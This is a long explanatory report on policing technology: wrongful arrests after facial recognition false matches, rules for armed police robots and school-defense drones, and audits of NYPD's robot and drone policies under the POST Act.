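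According to the complaint, an officer photographed the restaurant's security video on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran images of the suspect, apparently those photographs, through facial recognition and reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The investigating officer phoned Dillon, who said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A colleague then showed six photographs to the restaurant's manager, who had been busy during the incident but said she was "100%" sure the suspect was Dillon.

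The officer also asked for plate reader records on Dillon's two vehicles. No reader in the county had recorded either one from the day before the incident through the day after. That should have raised doubts, although it doesn't prove Dillon was at home, since a car can travel without being recorded. The manager's statement that the suspect was a regular customer should have raised doubts too. The officer left all of this out of the warrant application, along with the phone call. A judge signed the warrant, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

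The "93%" was the software's measure of how similar the two faces were, not the probability that they belonged to the same man. Florida's shared police database, which the sheriff's office can search, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one image in a million showed a stranger who scored as high as Dillon, a search of the whole database would return about 38 such images.

The agencies involved already had rules against what happened. Jacksonville Beach's policy described results as "strictly investigative leads". News From The States reports that the Jacksonville sheriff had said of any officer who offered a hit as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office". The Pinellas County sheriff's office, which runs the shared database, told ABC News that results are "never 'matches'" and that its training makes this clear. But the Jacksonville Beach policy did not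 specify what evidence an officer had to find or who had to check it. The judge could have refused the warrant, but was at best a nominal check because the officer had left out the evidence in Dillon's favor.

A trained examiner can make the same mistake even after comparing faces closely. In a Detroit case over stolen watches, a Michigan state examiner wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her later testimony that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern, the thickness of his lips". Police then showed six photographs to a store employee who hadn't been there during the theft. He also picked Williams, and police arrested Williams in January 2020.

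In St. Louis, detectives ran a blurry image of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask through facial recognition software and chose Christopher Gatlin from the results. The victim had a brain injury and said he remembered almost nothing. He first pointed to another man's photograph, but a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification, and prosecutors dropped the case.

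### Why a lineup adds so little

A photo lineup held after a facial recognition search mostly repeats the evidence from the search, though it looks like independent evidence. The software chose the suspect because he resembles the person in the video, and the witness is looking for the same resemblance.

A witness's lineup pick is weaker evidence of guilt when software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. If a witness picks the real culprit 60% of the time and an innocent suspect in an ordinary lineup 10% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 60/10, or six. If software chose the innocent suspect for his resemblance, the witness might pick him 50% of the time, and a pick would multiply the odds by only 60/50, or 1.2. These percentages are illustrative, but the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. In its complaint, the ACLU counts 15 publicly known wrongful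 arrests after false matches. In more than half of them, a witness picked the wrong person from a lineup.

In other cases the only confirmation was an officer's opinion that two photographs looked alike. Officers could often have ruled the person out with simple facts. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that New York police arrested a man eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Officers should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the face, such as height, phone location or where the person was that day.

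### Whether departments corroborate matches

The Washington Post identified 75 departments that use facial recognition. Only 23 supplied records detailed enough to show whether officers looked for other evidence. Of those, 15 arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

This shows that the written requirement for corroboration often fails, including in places that have never had a publicised wrongful arrest. The share of facial recognition arrests that lack corroboration may be lower than two-thirds, because one such arrest was enough to put a department among the 15. Departments that keep good records may also be more careful than the rest.

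The departments the Post named included one in Florence, Kentucky, where police had made four arrests without corroboration. The local prosecutor told the newspaper that he trusted officers to use "common sense". In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a Florence detective over another arrest. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the case is at an early stage.

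A ban on relying on a match alone can still allow police to arrest the wrong person if a lineup counts as corroboration. Jacksonville's sheriff's office arrested Jalil Richardson, who was in North Carolina at the time of the crime. Prosecutors told Action News Jax that an 85% match and two eyewitness identifications were enough for probable cause.

### What Detroit changed

Detroit first tried requiring more approvals. By 2023 its policy treated a match as only a lead and required both an analyst and a supervisor to approve it, according to BridgeDetroit. In a statement to the public radio network Michigan Public, quoted in its *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department described the process as three independent sign-offs. In February 2023, officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a false match and a lineup. The approvers were presumably looking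 at the same two faces, so a strong resemblance could have fooled all of them.

Williams's lawsuit ended in a settlement in June 2024, which a federal court can enforce for four years. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) lists the new requirements:

- Police need independent evidence against a suspect before they hold a lineup.
- A match plus a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must sign off.
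- Analysts must record the quality of the image. They must also record how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but did not come up.
- If prosecutors charge anyone in the case, they must receive these forms.
- Witnesses see photographs one at a time, and police can't tell them about the match.

The count of other photographs is particularly useful because it can give the reviewer a reason for doubt that they couldn't get from comparing the two faces. If the database holds six pictures of a man and the software returned only one, the resemblance may come from the angle or lighting of that picture.

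Detroit police ran 28 facial recognition searches in 2024 and nine in 2025, which was 91% fewer than in 2023. Only one of the nine produced a lead, compared with 60% of the 115 requests in 2020. The department attributes the decline to the new rules. It also publishes the number of searches that broke policy, and the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) for the first days of January lists none.

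The settlement has clearly made police use facial recognition less. It is too early to know whether it makes them better at confirming a match, because one lead in a year is almost no evidence. The settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The department told BridgeDetroit that the audit was finished but could not immediately provide a summary.

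### Error rates for identification from drones

Police drones in service appear to have no published error rates for plate reading, face matching or automatic following. Facial recognition is nearly perfect in laboratory tests with clear photographs, but a researcher told the Post that nobody has independently tested it as police typically use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list. *Regulating Police Robots* (Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari) reports that manufacturers have already put both face and plate recognition on some robots.

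Faces are probably harder to match in drone images than in most others. The ACLU's complaint lists low resolution, shadows and a face turned away from the camera among the factors that make a match less reliable. A drone at 200 feet that looks down at an angle of 30 degrees is 400 feet from the person's face. If it moves closer at the same height, the camera captures more of the top of the head. A zoom lens helps with the distance but not with the angle. With license plates, the pilot may be able to wait for a better view, which a fixed camera can't do, so a drone could be more accurate if pilots use that time.

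### When aerial video corrects a mistake

Drone video has also corrected human errors, as in Chula Vista's taco shop call, where the reported gun was a cigarette lighter. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, gives another example, in which police launched a drone where an officer would normally have raced to the scene with lights on. TechSpot reports that Flock presents the incident as evidence that drones can prevent dangerous encounters. A vendor chose this example, but the reasoning is sound.

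In the taco shop case, the operator had to work out what the man was holding, which the video could show directly. Video is less reliable for identifying a stranger, because two people can look alike however long the operator watches. Police can therefore trust a drone operator's report that a man is holding a lighter much more than a report that he is the person they are looking for.

A drone can still help with identification by giving officers more time. If one had followed the SUV in Sherwood, the officers could have held back until the dispatcher answered, with little risk of losing it. But they would have needed an instruction to wait, because a drone that keeps a suspected stolen car in view also makes the car easier to stop.

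## Ground robots, patrol and the use of force

The officers in Sherwood acted on a machine's mistake, but they held the guns themselves. When someone puts a weapon on a robot or drone, public debate often merges the question of whether a person controls the machine with the question of whether anyone may use it to hurt people. These questions are separate because a machine under full human control can still kill someone, and one that steers itself may carry only a camera.

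| Machine | Who steers it | Force it can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas police bomb robot, 2016 | Police officer nearby | Explosive charge |
| New York police robot dog, 2026 | Police officer at the scene | None |
| School defense drones, 2026 | Company pilot in another state | Pepper gel, ramming |
| K5 patrol robot | Software, on routine patrols | None |

There is no publicly known case of a police robot using force on a person without a human deciding to use it. The evidence is strongest for lethal force in the United States, where the Policing Project, a research center at New York University's law school, reports no killing by police robot since Dallas. The evidence is weaker for other countries. Isaacs and colleagues list police robots abroad that carried electric shock devices, pepper spray, tear gas or paintballs, but the list does not show who decided to fire.

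### The Dallas killing of 2016

On 7 July 2016 a gunman opened fire on officers policing a protest march in downtown Dallas and killed five of them. Police cornered him inside a community college building and negotiated with him for hours. When the talks broke down, the police chief, David Brown, asked his tactical team for a plan and approved the one they proposed. Officers attached about a pound of explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to the gunman and set off the charge, killing him. This was the first time police had killed a suspect with a robot, according to Har and Lauer (2022), in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*.

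An officer drove the robot by direct remote control (teleoperation), and people made every decision, including the target, the method and the moment. Their control was meaningful because the officers had hours to think, had talked to the gunman and knew how to operate the robot, and Brown could have refused. A rule requiring a human in the loop would have changed nothing, since people were already in control.

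The main dispute is whether police had to kill him at that point. Brown said the other options would have exposed officers to grave danger, and that he would do the same again. Critics replied that the gunman was trapped and police could have kept waiting. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in 2018.

Brown's case is fairly strong, since the man had just killed five people and was still armed. But sending a robot removes the most common reason for shooting a suspect, that an officer facing him must fire or be killed. Nobody had to face this gunman while the robot approached, so the justification had to rest on what he might do next or what would have happened if officers had gone in.

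### San Francisco's vote and its reversal

Dallas police had improvised, but San Francisco tried to write rules in advance because a state law, AB 481, requires elected officials to approve military equipment for police. On 29 November 2022 the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with robots in extreme cases. The police department wanted the option of sending in a robot with an explosive charge. It had no armed robots and said it did not plan to put guns on any.

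Under the policy, police could do this only if lives were in imminent danger and the danger outweighed any other option. The supervisors added that officers first had to try other force or de-escalation, or conclude that these would not work, and that only a few senior officers could approve it. This put a named person in the loop, but it would probably not have prevented a repeat of Dallas, where the police had negotiated first, the chief had approved the plan, and everyone involved believed the alternatives were worse.

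A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself, banned robots from using lethal force for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. Neither the robots nor the evidence about them had changed, so the reversal mostly reflected public opinion. Oakland police had dropped a similar request in October.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) credits San Francisco as the first city to ban its police from using deadly force by robot, but objects that such a ban is too narrow because it still allows pepper spray, Tasers and rubber bullets. The EFF also wants laws to name both drones and robots, so that police cannot avoid a ban on one by using the other.

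### Who decides whether a police drone may carry a weapon

Few laws deal directly with armed police robots. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 prohibits arming a drone with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's permission, and defines a dangerous weapon as anything that is used to kill or seriously injure someone, or easily could be. *Pepper Spray Drones in Schools* (Magill, 2025) identifies two gaps in the law. Pepper spray may not count as a dangerous weapon, and the FAA does not regulate flights inside buildings. The law also does not cover ground robots.

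State legislators have tried to restrict armed drones and robots by law. In 2014 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required warrants for most police drone flights and banned weapons on drones. The governor vetoed it because he thought the exceptions to the warrant requirement were too narrow, so the weapons ban failed largely because of a dispute over warrants. New York's proposed Responsible Robotics Act would restrict armed robots but exempts police. The exemption may make the bill easier to pass, but where it applies, police departments would still decide whether to use armed robots.

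Departments or manufacturers have therefore set many of the limits on police themselves. Brookhaven, Chula Vista and Montgomery County could rewrite their policies against arming drones, and manufacturers can change their minds too.

In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the police equipment company Axon announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser. Axon promised that humans would make every decision to use force. The promise did not satisfy its ethics board, and most of the board's members resigned. They feared that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would take over the drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Axon paused the project.

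Isaacs and colleagues report that Axon paused the idea but has not ruled it out. They say the company later bought a manufacturer whose drones can carry a "sound distraction system" that fires five blasts of 165 decibels. A handgun shot, at about 140 decibels, is loud enough to damage hearing immediately. A department could buy the system as a distraction device without ever discussing whether it is a weapon.

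Skydio had also publicly promised not to weaponize its aircraft. On a podcast on 15 June 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, distanced the company from that promise, which was still on its website, and called weaponization "not our place to decide" (DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026)). Bry said Skydio had wrongly led people to believe that it would stop the military from arming its drones.

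The EFF interprets this as a signal that Skydio will not restrict any of its customers. That goes further than Bry's answer, since he was talking about the military and did not announce an armed police drone. But the EFF is right that a company's ethics are a weak substitute for a law, because the company can abandon them in an interview. The EFF was still asking for legislation in November 2026 (Guariglia, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*).

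### Who flies the school drones

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, has revived Axon's idea in a different form. It sells a system called Campus Guardian Angel, in which small drones stored in boxes inside a school attack a gunman if a teacher raises the alarm. In July 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer counted at least nine schools that were due to have the drones: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. The Georgia number was less certain because the schools chosen there were still deciding whether to take part, according to WABE's *5 Georgia high schools to begin testing drones to stop mass shootings*.

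The first was Deltona High School in Florida. It has 13 boxes with three drones each in busy areas such as the cafeteria and gym (WPTV's *Florida begins deploying drones at schools to stop mass shootings*). The pilots could launch them by October, according to Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026). The drones had not been used in a real shooting when the Inquirer reported on them.

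The company's employees fly the drones from Austin, about 1,000 miles from Deltona, using live video and a three-dimensional map of the school. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that the crew includes five pilots from competitive drone racing, experienced 911 dispatchers and former members of police tactical teams. People often ask Bill King, a co-founder, whether artificial intelligence flies the drones. He tells them it does not, and says they find this reassuring (*Drones to fight school shooters?*, Dawn, 2026).

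Software helps raise the alarm. Schools in Deltona's county use AI to detect guns on camera, and King told a local station that his team would receive the location and a picture of the person (ClickOrlando's *Deltona High School will deploy new drones for emergencies on campus* (2026)). A human still looks at the picture before anything happens. But if the software mistakes a phone or a tripod for a rifle, the pilot will start the flight expecting a gunman, as officers do when a gunshot sensor alerts them to a "shooting".

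The Texas Tribune reports that staff in Austin also check an alarm while they are activating the drones. This makes sense because a drone hovering in an empty corridor does little harm, and a few seconds could save lives. But nobody has to confirm the emergency before takeoff, so the most important human decision comes later, when the pilot sees someone on the screen.

### Who authorises force, and how quickly

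The company describes three steps, according to *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (Prieur, 2025). The pilot sounds a siren and orders the person to drop the gun, then uses pepper spray, then flies the drone into the person at 50 or 60 miles an hour. If the person is already shooting, the team goes straight to pepper gel or ramming, the company's director of tactical operations told Agence France-Presse in May 2026.

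The company calls its drones nonlethal, which is probably too generous when they hit someone. Its chief executive, Justin Marston, compares the impact to a blow from a baseball bat. At the weight reported in Dawn, about two pounds, a drone flying at 60 miles an hour carries about 330 joules of energy, nearly three times as much as a 90-mile-an-hour fastball. Other reports give a weight of up to six pounds, which would raise the energy to about 980 joules. A plastic drone that breaks on impact transfers only part of this energy, but a hit to the head could still cause a serious injury.

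It is less clear who may order any of this. In April 2025 Marston told Magill that the company was still working out when the drones would use force and who would take responsibility for it. By November, only a sworn school district officer could authorise force in the trials then under way, according to The Washington Times (2025). The coverage of the 2026 pilots describes what the company's operators will do but does not mention an officer's approval, so it is unclear whether the rule still applies.

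Even if it does, it is hard to see how an officer's approval would work at the speed the company promises. Marston's targets are to respond within 5 seconds of the call, confront the gunman within 15 and stop him within 50. An officer would have about 10 seconds between the response and the confrontation to answer the pilot, understand the video and approve. Deltona has one school resource officer, a deputy who would presumably be running towards the gunfire. Georgia intends to test the drones in schools with and without such officers, and it is not obvious who would authorise force in the schools without them.

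An officer who must approve a pilot's use of force could watch the same video from the control room, with no other duties, or could approve in advance, for example by agreeing that pilots may use pepper gel on anyone who is shooting. Approval in advance is reasonable, and police commanders do something similar when they set rules for a raid. But the pilot alone would then decide, during the attack, whether the figure on the screen is the shooter, and the officer's authority would be only a nominal check on that judgment.

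### What a pilot could get wrong

Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told the Inquirer that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the attacker. The second mistake seems especially likely at a school like Deltona, which also has guardians, Florida's term for armed school staff and guards. If a guardian runs down a corridor with a pistol, a pilot watching from Texas who doesn't know them has a second or two to recognise that they aren't the attacker.

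The alarm may not help much. Another consultant told Blad that several teachers often press their buttons at once, and that the attacker may have moved by the time anyone works out where the shooting started. The EFF warns that an attacker could fire at the drone and hit people behind it. King welcomes such shots because they are not aimed at students, but they could still hit students.

The drones also can't open doors. They can break some windows, but Marston says that if a gunman shuts himself in a place they can't reach, the drones will guard the area. The founders cite the Uvalde shooting as their inspiration, but the killer there was in a closed classroom for most of the 77 minutes that police took to reach him.

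Supporters have a serious reply, which is that a drone could act before the police arrive. Marston says most of the killing in a school shooting happens in the first two minutes, while the police typically take three to eight minutes to get there. A drone that makes the attacker duck for 30 seconds could save several people. The company also argues that its weapons are safer than a school officer's pistol, and a mistaken burst of pepper gel is clearly better than a mistaken bullet. But an officer with a pistol still comes, so the school now has two groups of people who might choose the wrong target.

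The planned evaluations won't measure the most important risk, which is that a pilot will attack the wrong person or hesitate too long over the right one. Florida intends to count violent incidents, measure response times and ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. A company employee told WPTV that success would mean a greater feeling of safety and perhaps some deterrence. The pilots' errors could be measured without waiting for a shooting. The company already runs drills with actors, and it could include armed guardians, plainclothes officers and running students without telling the pilots who they are. An independent observer could then count how often pilots make each error.

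Settling who pays for a mistake would also help. The company told The Washington Times that it has up to $5 million in insurance for each bystander injured by a flash grenade or pepper round. Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, finds it unclear whether an injured student could successfully sue the school or whether it would have immunity similar to that of the police. The school reportedly refused to allow Tasers and pellet guns on the drones because they might hit the wrong person, which suggests that administrators take the risk seriously.

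### The case for and against force from a distance

The best argument for remote force is that a robot does not need to defend itself. An officer who sees a man reach for his waistband may have half a second to decide whether to shoot, but one watching through a robot's camera can wait and see what he takes out, and the worst outcome is a broken robot. A robot with a less-lethal weapon might also let police end some standoffs without using a gun.

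Police have already used unarmed robots to reduce danger. In 2016 the Los Angeles County sheriff's department used a robot to take a gun from a man who had barricaded himself. In June 2026 the Sacramento County sheriff's office reported that a drone with a magnet had disarmed a suspect during a tactical operation, according to *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026). These cases support putting a robot between officers and a suspect, but they offer much weaker support for arming it, since the robots helped by removing a weapon.

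How much extra time a robot gives officers also depends heavily on the situation. They gain time if the suspect threatens mainly them, because they can stay away, but they gain almost none if he is shooting at other people, as in the active shooter example that supporters usually use to defend armed robots.

Opponents worry that police will use force more readily when they can do it remotely. The Policing Project describes the concern that officers may find it easier to hurt a figure on a screen than a person in front of them. It adds that weapons can misfire and that hackers can take over a system. The concern about distance is plausible but almost untested in policing, because there has been only one killing to study. Distance could also reduce the use of force, since fear makes people shoot too soon and a remote operator has less to fear. Researchers could test this by giving officers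 the same simulated encounters in person and through a robot's camera, and comparing how often and how early they use force.

There is better evidence that remote operators have poorer information. The New York Police Department, which is not opposed to robots, lists restricted camera angles, inadequate lighting and video transmission problems among their limitations. Newer robots have better cameras, but an operator still can't look over his shoulder at the scene, and may not hear a bystander shout that the man with the gun is an off-duty officer.

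The Policing Project concludes that police should not use robots for force at all for now. Its proposed moratorium would prohibit agencies from:

- equipping a robot with a weapon for use against a person;
- using a robot in any way that is reasonably likely to kill or injure someone;
- using a robot to threaten anyone physically.

The moratorium on armed robots covers less-lethal weapons as well as lethal ones. One reason is that oversight of the police is weak and the law often shields officers from liability, which makes a new kind of force unusually risky. The other is that there is too little research on how armed robots affect people. The Policing Project suggests a task force could study the question and decide what safeguards would be needed before the moratorium ends. It addresses human operators in a separate rule.

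Having a human operator would not satisfy the moratorium, so San Francisco's original policy and the police action in Dallas would both have violated it. The second prohibition also covers improvised weapons, which a ban on weaponized models would miss. Police would lose the option of using an armed robot even in a case as extreme as Dallas, and supporters of armed robots can fairly ask what the officers there should have done instead. The Policing Project answers, in part, that an unregulated attempt that goes wrong could turn the public against all police robots, including the ones that search for survivors.

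The moratorium may still not cover the most advanced American example, the school drones, because it applies to policing agencies and a private company flies the drones. They arguably fall under it if a sworn officer has to authorise force, but may not if the company's pilots decide for themselves. The moratorium could therefore exempt the arrangement with less police oversight. Legislators could avoid this by banning the weapon regardless of who operates it.

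### Patrol robots that nobody steers

Some police robots, by contrast, have no weapon and little human control. Isaacs and colleagues describe a range of control that starts with teleoperation. Further along, the operator sends a robot to a place and can override it on the way, which leaves the operator on the loop. At the far end, the operator sets a general goal, and some robots can patrol an area without supervision. The best-known example is the K5, made by the California company Knightscope. It is a tall, rounded robot on wheels that drives itself and records video.

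Police in Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, had a Knightscope patrol robot in a park in 2019. When a fight broke out, a woman ran to the robot and pressed its emergency button. It told her to step out of the way and continued on its route, and someone else had to phone 911. NBC News reported that the button's calls went to Knightscope instead of the police because the robot was still being tested.

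The robot hurt nobody, but it looked like a substitute for a police officer, and its button did not reach anyone who could help. The woman lost time because she trusted it. A rule about weapons would not have prevented this failure, because it did not involve a decision about force. The department needed to either connect the button to a dispatcher or cover it.

New York police began testing the K5 in the Times Square subway station in September 2023 and stopped using it after about five months. The robot could not climb stairs, which limited where it could patrol. Officers also accompanied it on its night shifts, which eliminated most of the staff savings that are the main reason to buy a robot that patrols alone.

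Other countries have given patrol robots small enforcement tasks. In 2021 Singapore tested robots that looked for people smoking in prohibited areas, and police in Tunisia used robots to enforce a curfew during the pandemic. Singapore's police introduced patrol robots at Changi Airport in 2023. These machines detect, warn or call for help, and human officers make any arrest. But a smoking fine still matters to the person who receives it, and in such programs it is more practical to ask whether an officer checks the robot's evidence first than whether the robot might attack someone.

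### Who controls New York's robots

New York's current policy for its tactical robots requires much more human control than the K5 had. NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026), dated 4 February, covers a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, which the department calls Digidog, and two smaller tracked machines. A trained operator must steer the robot manually, stay at the scene and keep continuous control. The operator also directs each movement of the robot's arm. A supervisor from one of two specialist units decides whether using a robot is appropriate.

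Under the policy, the robots carry no weapons, and police may not use them for offensive actions, crowd control or immobilizing a suspect. Police also may not use them for routine patrol or surveillance, or with facial recognition. The policy prohibits using a robot as a weapon or to harm someone intentionally, which would cover an improvised bomb like the one in Dallas.

Keeping the operator at the scene is a valuable condition that drone programs gave up. An operator there can hear what is happening, ask the officers at the door what they have seen, and notice if the video lags behind events. This is also practical for ground robots, because they are slow (Digidog walks at 3.5 miles an hour at most) and police use them only for emergencies such as hostage situations and hazardous materials. With such occasional use, police face little of the pressure to remove the operator that dozens of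 flights a day created in drone programs.

The department wrote these rules for itself and can add new uses by publishing an addendum. It must log the purpose of each deployment, the operator and the person who authorised it. It does not keep the robots' video or audio, which protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter but also makes the promise of continuous control difficult to verify. An auditor could learn from the log who was supposed to be driving, but would have to rely on the officers' word, or on other cameras at the scene, to learn what the robot did.

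## Written policies compared with what audits found

New York's policy for its ground robots requires close human control, but outsiders have little means of checking whether the city follows it. An inspector general did check the city's drone policy against police practice in December 2024, and found that some units were launching drones without the approvals it required. The department accepted the criticism and rewrote the policy, but the new version no longer requires some of those approvals.

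### What the POST Act requires

New York's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020, requires the police department to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies. Each policy must cover ten subjects, including what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long police keep the data, and how the department checks that officers follow the rules. The department must post a draft at least 90 days before using a new technology and give the public 45 days to comment. If it later uses the technology in a way the policy does not cover, it must publish an addendum.

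The law requires the police department to disclose its policies but not to get them approved. The police commissioner must consider the comments but decides on the final text, and the City Council receives a copy but has no vote. The law also sets no minimum amount of human control, so the department could let software launch every drone as long as it disclosed this. Disclosure is still useful because it gives an auditor something to compare with practice. The inspector general for the police, in the city's Department of Investigation, must audit the policies every year.

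NYPD lawyer Michael Gerber told the City Council in February 2025 that the department had published 37 policies and amended them 16 times, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's compliance efforts with the POST Act* (2025). But the department had covered its robot dog in a policy on "situational awareness cameras", and the inspector general had objected twice. The robot dog now has its own policy because New York City Council's *Local Law 56* (2025) requires a separate one for any technology that differs in function.

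### What the inspector general found

The New York City Department of Investigation's *Report Assessing NYPD's Compliance with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act* (2024) examined the NYPD's September 2023 drone policy. Under that policy, only the Technical Assistance Response Unit (TARU), a group of equipment specialists, could fly NYPD drones. A commanding officer, executive officer or duty captain had to request each flight, and TARU then decided whether the flight was appropriate.

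In practice, five other parts of the department ran their own drone programs without TARU's supervision. A Transit Bureau team that looked for young people riding on top of subway trains decided for itself when and where to fly. Pilots in the DFR program monitored 911 calls and could launch without a request from anyone. This was reasonable, because finding a captain to approve each flight would use up much of the time the program is meant to save. However, the written policy implied that a captain was involved.

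The policy also misdescribed the chain of command. According to the policy, the head of the drone program reported directly to the Chief of Department, the highest-ranking uniformed officer. But the police had merged several drone units into one team in August 2024, and that team's commander reported to a deputy commissioner.

Several of the drones could do more than the policy disclosed. The policy described them as aircraft controlled remotely by an operator, but the inspector general found that some models among the department's 98 drones could fly without an operator. The Nightingale Blackbird could patrol on a schedule, recharge itself and take off in response to a security alarm. Some DJI drones could lock their cameras onto a person or vehicle and follow it. The policy also left out night vision, three-dimensional mapping, two-way audio and an attachment for breaking windows. The inspector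 general learned of many of these features from manufacturers' manuals and brochures. The inspector general found no records showing that police were using the autonomous features.

The inspector general could not determine whether officers followed the policy on individual flights. The office asked for every unit's deployment records in May 2024. Some arrived on 13 December, five days before the report came out, and they covered only the Transit Bureau. The department also supplied two of its three FAA waivers, leaving out the one that allowed DFR flights without a visual observer. In the ShotSpotter audit, the city comptroller could measure how often alerts were confirmed because the office had records of what officers found, but the inspector general had no similar records for most drone flights.

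Albert Fox Cahn, who directs a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, told amNewYork that the drone program was "blatantly illegal". His claim goes further than the audit, which found that the department had failed to make disclosures the law requires but reached no conclusion about whether the flights were lawful.

### The department's reply and the new policy

In a March 2025 letter, NYPD (2025) accepted all ten of the inspector general's recommendations. The letter restates each one in a sentence and gives no dates. NYPD's new policy, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), followed in February 2026, when the amended POST Act required the department to update all its policies.

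The following table compares the policy that the inspector general audited with the original, NYPD's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021). The audited version kept the 2021 rules on who requests a flight, who flies and who keeps the log.

| | 2021 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an emergency flight | A commanding officer, executive officer or duty captain, then TARU | Any police personnel can request a flight; no approver named |
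| Approving other flights | The same | A commanding or executive officer assigned to TARU, then TARU staff |
| Approving uses the policy does not foresee | Chief of Department | Chief of Department or a designee |
| Flying the drone | TARU members with an FAA certificate | Any trained personnel with an FAA certificate |
| Autonomous functions | None mentioned | Circling a scene, flying set routes, and tracking a person or vehicle, under a pilot's supervision |
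| Head of the drone program reports to | Chief of Department | Not stated |
| Contents of the flight log | Date, time, location, purpose, flight time, pilot and authorising member | Automated flight information; contents not listed |

The new policy is better in several ways. It lists the drone models and discloses that software can track people. Every pilot must hold an FAA certificate and demonstrate basic flying skill. Police now keep drone video for 39 months instead of 30 days, which reduces the privacy of the people filmed but gives investigators far more time to find out what happened on a flight.

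In April 2026, the New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* counted seven of the ten recommendations as fully implemented. The other three, on who operates the drones, who reports to whom and who keeps the data, were only partly implemented. The reporting line is the clearest example of a requirement that disappeared without a formal repeal. After the audit found that the police department was not following it, the department left it out of its written policy, so the actual arrangement no longer breaks any written rule.

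The inspector general was arguably generous in counting the recommendation to disclose all the drones' capabilities as fully implemented. The new policy gives the Blackbird's top speed and describes its cameras, but does not mention that the drone can take off in response to an alarm, which would remove a person from the launch decision. The department may never use that feature, but the POST Act requires a description of what a technology can do.

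The public also seems to have had no formal chance to comment on the changes. The NYPD's web page for these policies, *POST Act*, dates the drone policy to February 2026 but shows a comment period that closed in February 2021. The law clearly guarantees public comment on a proposed policy for a new technology, but it is less clear whether a rewritten policy for an existing technology counts as a proposal.

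### Emergency flights with no named approver

The 2021 policy required a senior officer's decision for every flight, and the 2026 policy requires it only "during non-emergency situations". In an emergency, police personnel can request a drone, but the policy does not identify who decides whether to send it. Its section on the DFR program also leaves out who deploys the drones, which "are deployed remotely to select priority public safety calls". The audit suggests that the pilot does. That rule would be defensible, but the department has not written it down, so nobody could show that a launch by someone else, or by software, had broken it.

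The policy instead approves drone flights for categories of call: searches for missing people, ShotSpotter alerts, robberies, grand larcenies, and "other crimes in progress as needed". A call that fits one of these categories can lead to a flight without further approval from a supervisor. As with drones that launch on a gunshot alert, the human check happens earlier, when someone chooses the categories. But the policy does not require anyone to review the resulting flights, and the last category is so broad that the list would rarely need to change.

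The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Unmanned Aircraft System Procedures* still require the commander of a special enforcement team to authorise or deny every request for a drone, and they let the operator refuse to fly on safety grounds. Approving each flight suits a specialist unit better than a program that tries to reach 911 calls within a minute or two. New York's drone-as-first-responder program made 1,715 flights in the first nine months of 2024, or about six a day. A supervisor could easily have approved that many, so the objection to individual approval was the delay rather than the workload.

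The figures below show how many of New York's flights now fall into broad categories. They come from the department's quarterly reports, as compiled by the New York City Department of Investigation.

| Category of flight | 2022 | 2023 | January to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone as first responder | None | None | 1,715 |
| "Public safety, emergency, or other situation" approved by the Chief of Department | 5 | 387 | 817 |
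| Specific purposes, such as searches, warrants and hostage situations | 29 | 66 | 214 |
| Training and testing | 102 | 111 | 125 |

The first two categories made up 88% of flights in 2024, and neither shows what police were looking for. A critic quoted in StateScoop's *NYPD drone flights increase with little public oversight* argued that the "other situation" category could hide many undisclosed purposes. The figures can't show whether it does.

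The category's name also implies that the Chief of Department, the top uniformed officer, personally approves each flight. That was plausible in 2022, when there were five such flights all year, but by 2024 there were about three a day. The chief may have considered each one, but it seems more likely that a subordinate did or that the chief had given standing permission. The policy had allowed a designee to approve these flights since at least September 2023, and it does not specify the designee's rank.

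Even the approval still required for non-emergency flights may not work as written. The 2026 policy gives the decision to an executive assigned to TARU, but TARU's drone operations became part of the new Drone Team in August 2024. The inspector general had recommended that the policy be updated to reflect this, but it was not. Unless the department has reorganised again, the only approver the policy still names belongs to a unit that no longer runs the drones.

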